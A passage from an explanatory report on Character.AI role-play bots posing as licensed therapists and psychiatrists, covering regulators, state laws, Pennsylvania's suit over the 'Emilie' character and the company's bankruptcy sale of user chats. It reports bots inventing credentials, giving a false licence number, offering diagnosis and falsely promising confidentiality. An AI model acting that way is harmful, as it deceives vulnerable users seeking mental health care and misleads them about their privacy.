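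The testers in all four cases were looking for failures. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a bot will claim a licence or promise confidentiality, since one transcript proves that it can, but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users get dangerous advice. Three of the five characters in the 2026 test didn't produce a plan for stopping Prozac, and one of those suggested that the user talk to their psychiatrist. To estimate how often users get dangerous advice, clinicians would have to assess a random sample of real conversations, which they could get only with the help of Character.AI or its users.

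## Regulators, the Pennsylvania lawsuit and the company's bankruptcy

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Character.AI and six other companies whose chatbots can act as companions to hand over internal records. The others included Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The agency asked how each company develops and approves characters, tests them for harm to children and teenagers, warns users about risks, makes money from users' attention and handles what they type.

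The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. The APA had wanted more than a study. To enforce Section 5 against Character.AI, the FTC would have to investigate the company itself, conclude that a practice was deceptive or unfair, and then bring a complaint or negotiate a settlement, as it did with DoNotPay. A study may produce only a report, although the FTC can use what it learns in a later case. As of early December 2026, almost two years after Evans wrote his letter, the agency doesn't appear to have published any findings or brought a case against Character.AI.

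Texas addressed the mental health claims more directly. In August 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. He sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are orders for documents and answers about suspected violations. He was concerned about invented qualifications and false promises of confidentiality, as the consumer groups had been in their June complaint.

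The Texas investigation does not seem to have led to a lawsuit. In October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general reported that only Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That suit, filed in January 2026, also names the founders. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

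### State laws on AI and professional licences

California, Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that could apply to therapist characters. None was written specifically for role-play sites, so whether each law covers these characters depends on its wording.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is the law that best fits these bots. It applies existing restrictions on health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and it covers a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising. It also forbids wording implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A character that claims a California psychology licence in a chat seems to fall squarely within this law, whoever wrote its description. Character.AI could still argue that its notices prevent any such implication. A character that is called "Therapist" but never mentions a licence is a harder case.

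Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, regulates therapy itself rather than the use of professional titles. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, but Character.AI couldn't easily claim that exemption for a character that introduces itself as a therapist and asks about the user's symptoms. The company would have to argue that it offers stories about therapy and that users understand them that way. Unlike California's law, the Illinois Act could apply even to a bot that clearly discloses that it is software.

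Nevada's AB 406, which took effect in July 2025, bars AI providers from representing that a system, or any "avatar or embodiment" of it, is a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. That phrase describes a Character.AI persona well. When the system itself makes the claim, the provider breaks this rule only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to do so. Character.AI has known since at least 2024 that its characters claim to hold licences, but that is arguably different from knowingly causing them to. The law also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, which a general role-play model probably isn't.

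By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Pennsylvania is not among them, and its lawsuit against Character.AI relied on a 1985 medical licensing law.

### Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie"

Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, set up a task force in early 2026 to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. One of its investigators opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named "Emilie" from the many results. The character's description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May as case 220 MD 2026, recounts the conversation.

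The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes, said it had worked in Philadelphia for a time, and gave the licence number PS306189, which isn't a valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

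The investigator's conversation with "Emilie" is better evidence than the Consumer Federation of America's exchange with its own "Trauma therapist", because the investigator asked whether the character had a licence, whereas the Federation congratulated its character on having one. But it is a single conversation with a minor character, which had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April, a tiny fraction of the count for "Psychologist". That hardly matters for the lawsuit, because the state has to prove a violation, not estimate how common violations are.

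The claim rests on the Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful for anyone without a Pennsylvania licence to practise medicine, offer to practise it, or hold themselves out as authorised to do so. The law firm Cooley (2026) identifies the last of these as the core of the case: the bot used the title of psychiatrist, claimed a licence and gave a false licence number. On this theory, Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove that the conversation amounted to treatment or that the advice was bad.

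The Act also allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it has injured anyone, since licensing laws are meant to keep unqualified people away from patients before anything goes wrong. The state's case is therefore much simpler than the parents' suits, which had to connect a chatbot's words to a child's behaviour or death. It also avoids the question under Section 5 of whether a reasonable consumer would have believed the bot.

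Pennsylvania is asking for a correspondingly narrow remedy, an injunction (a court order) to stop the conduct. The state wants to stop the bots from posing as doctors and offering medical advice, according to NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The governor's office called the suit the first of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

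Character.AI's usual defence, that its characters are entertainment, fits "Emilie" fairly well. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play, and the investigator had created his own character to talk to Emilie.

The state's best argument is that the character went beyond fiction by offering the user an assessment of his own condition, and that the software gave a false answer to a factual question about Pennsylvania's register. Character.AI could correctly reply that the investigator was only playing a patient, but nothing in the chat distinguished him from someone who was depressed.

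The Act regulates persons, and "Emilie" isn't one, so Pennsylvania says that Character Technologies, the company behind the site, broke the law by allowing the character to present itself as a doctor. The company could answer that it has never held itself out as a physician and that a user wrote "Doctor of psychiatry". But the company's own model produced the licence number, which is a problem for that answer, as it was in the consumer groups' argument about Section 230.

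No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026. Even a clear win for Pennsylvania would leave much of the site unaffected. The State Board of Medicine brought the case under a law about medicine and surgery, so an injunction would most naturally cover characters that claim to be doctors. Psychologists have their own board and statute, and a character called "Therapist" that claims no licence might break neither law.

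### Other services gave false licence numbers too

The month after the suit, a reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA tried a similar test on other chatbots. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes how the reporter gave lists of symptoms to bots on ten popular companion and role-play services and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five of the services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) supplied false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

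Some of the five results are more damning than others. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie was a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors", and it suggested that the symptoms could come from depression. Replika's bot at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told the bot it was a doctor. A user who has just given that instruction is unlikely to be fooled by the answer, but someone who finds "Dr. Jenna" through a search has no such reminder that the role is made up.

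Character.AI's bots are therefore not the only ones that falsely claim to be licensed. The results for the general-purpose chatbots also add to the consumer groups' evidence that companies can prevent such claims. This helps Pennsylvania because a court is more likely to order a company to do something its competitors already do.

### How the family lawsuits ended

The parents' cases will give Pennsylvania's court little guidance. Judge Conway's May 2025 order in Megan Garcia's suit left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A trial or an appeal might have produced a firmer answer, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. Jones reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, after the settlement.

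Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot contributed to Sewell Setzer's death or to J.F.'s hostility towards his parents, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Other courts can consider her reasoning but don't have to follow it.

### The bankruptcy and the states' notice

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liability from lawsuits. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, so that buyers wouldn't inherit them.

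Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia responded with a notice of interest, a filing that declares a party's stake in a case and reserves its right to object later. They wrote that their investigations had found possible violations, including some involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals. No court has tested these findings. The attorneys general had tried to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy but "could not reach agreement", according to Bot Mutiny.

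The notice also listed nine conditions for any buyer, including removing characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. This goes further than the APA, which had mainly wanted bots to stop misrepresenting themselves. It might also remove harmless fiction, such as a surgeon in a hospital drama, depending on what "hold themselves out" means. The states also wanted better age checks, crisis safeguards and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. Character.AI's 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

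Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily stop Pennsylvania's suit. Filing for bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers, which include protecting public health. Under that exception, a state can seek and enforce an injunction but can't collect money, so if Kentucky won financial penalties, it would have to claim them in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors.

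A sale creates a more practical difficulty, because Character Technologies would no longer run the site and Pennsylvania might have to add the new owner to the case or file a new one. Buying the assets "free and clear" would protect the new owner from many claims about the past, but the state could still sue over new conversations if "Emilie" went on claiming to be a Pennsylvania psychiatrist.

### What happens to the therapy chats

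The states also worried about the chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that Character.AI holds what users told its therapist characters, including private conversations about their mental health. In the November dispute over the sale, the attorneys general counted more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

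Bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection, depending on what the company promised. If a company told customers that it wouldn't transfer their data to outsiders, it can sell the data in breach of that policy only after the court has an independent privacy ombudsman review the sale and then approves it. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general pointed to a line in the same policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous".

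The characters had been much clearer about privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing in which the Trustee quoted a bot that called itself a "safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission. The states' notice quoted a similar promise from a therapist character that Hengesbach and Winters had tested. Such a reply probably doesn't count as company policy, since nobody at Character.AI wrote or approved it. But users received it when they asked directly about privacy, just as they were deciding what to reveal.

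Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By 18 November the Trustee had appointed Lucy Thomson to the role. Meanwhile, Character.AI had named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. The bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and the contract named no parent company or investors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal also depended on a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users.

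Forty-two attorneys general objected on 20 November, arguing that the buyer would be free to ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and pass the chats to another owner. They mentioned users, including minors, who had shared personal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. Texas is not among the 41 states in the coalition, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

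Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". The new owner would keep the site running, and users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

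Under these terms, an adult's conversations with a therapist character would go to Smirks and Pangs along with everything else in the account. The announcement includes no separate protection for them and no commitment to remove therapist characters. Accounts of users under 18, and their data, would not be transferred. That meets one of the states' main demands, but it covers only minors whom Character.AI has identified. The states believe the company misclassified many teenagers as adults between 2022 and 2025, when it didn't check ages adequately. If a 15-year-old gave a false birth date before confiding in "Psychologist", those chats could therefore be included in the sale.

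Excluding chats from the transfer also doesn't remove them from any models already trained on them. Jones warns that a model can retain personal information that someone may later be able to extract. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data as well, citing earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy algorithms built from improperly collected information. Such an order could be very costly, since the models generate every reply on the site and a buyer would have to replace them.

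The sale still needs court approval. Judge Shannon is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.
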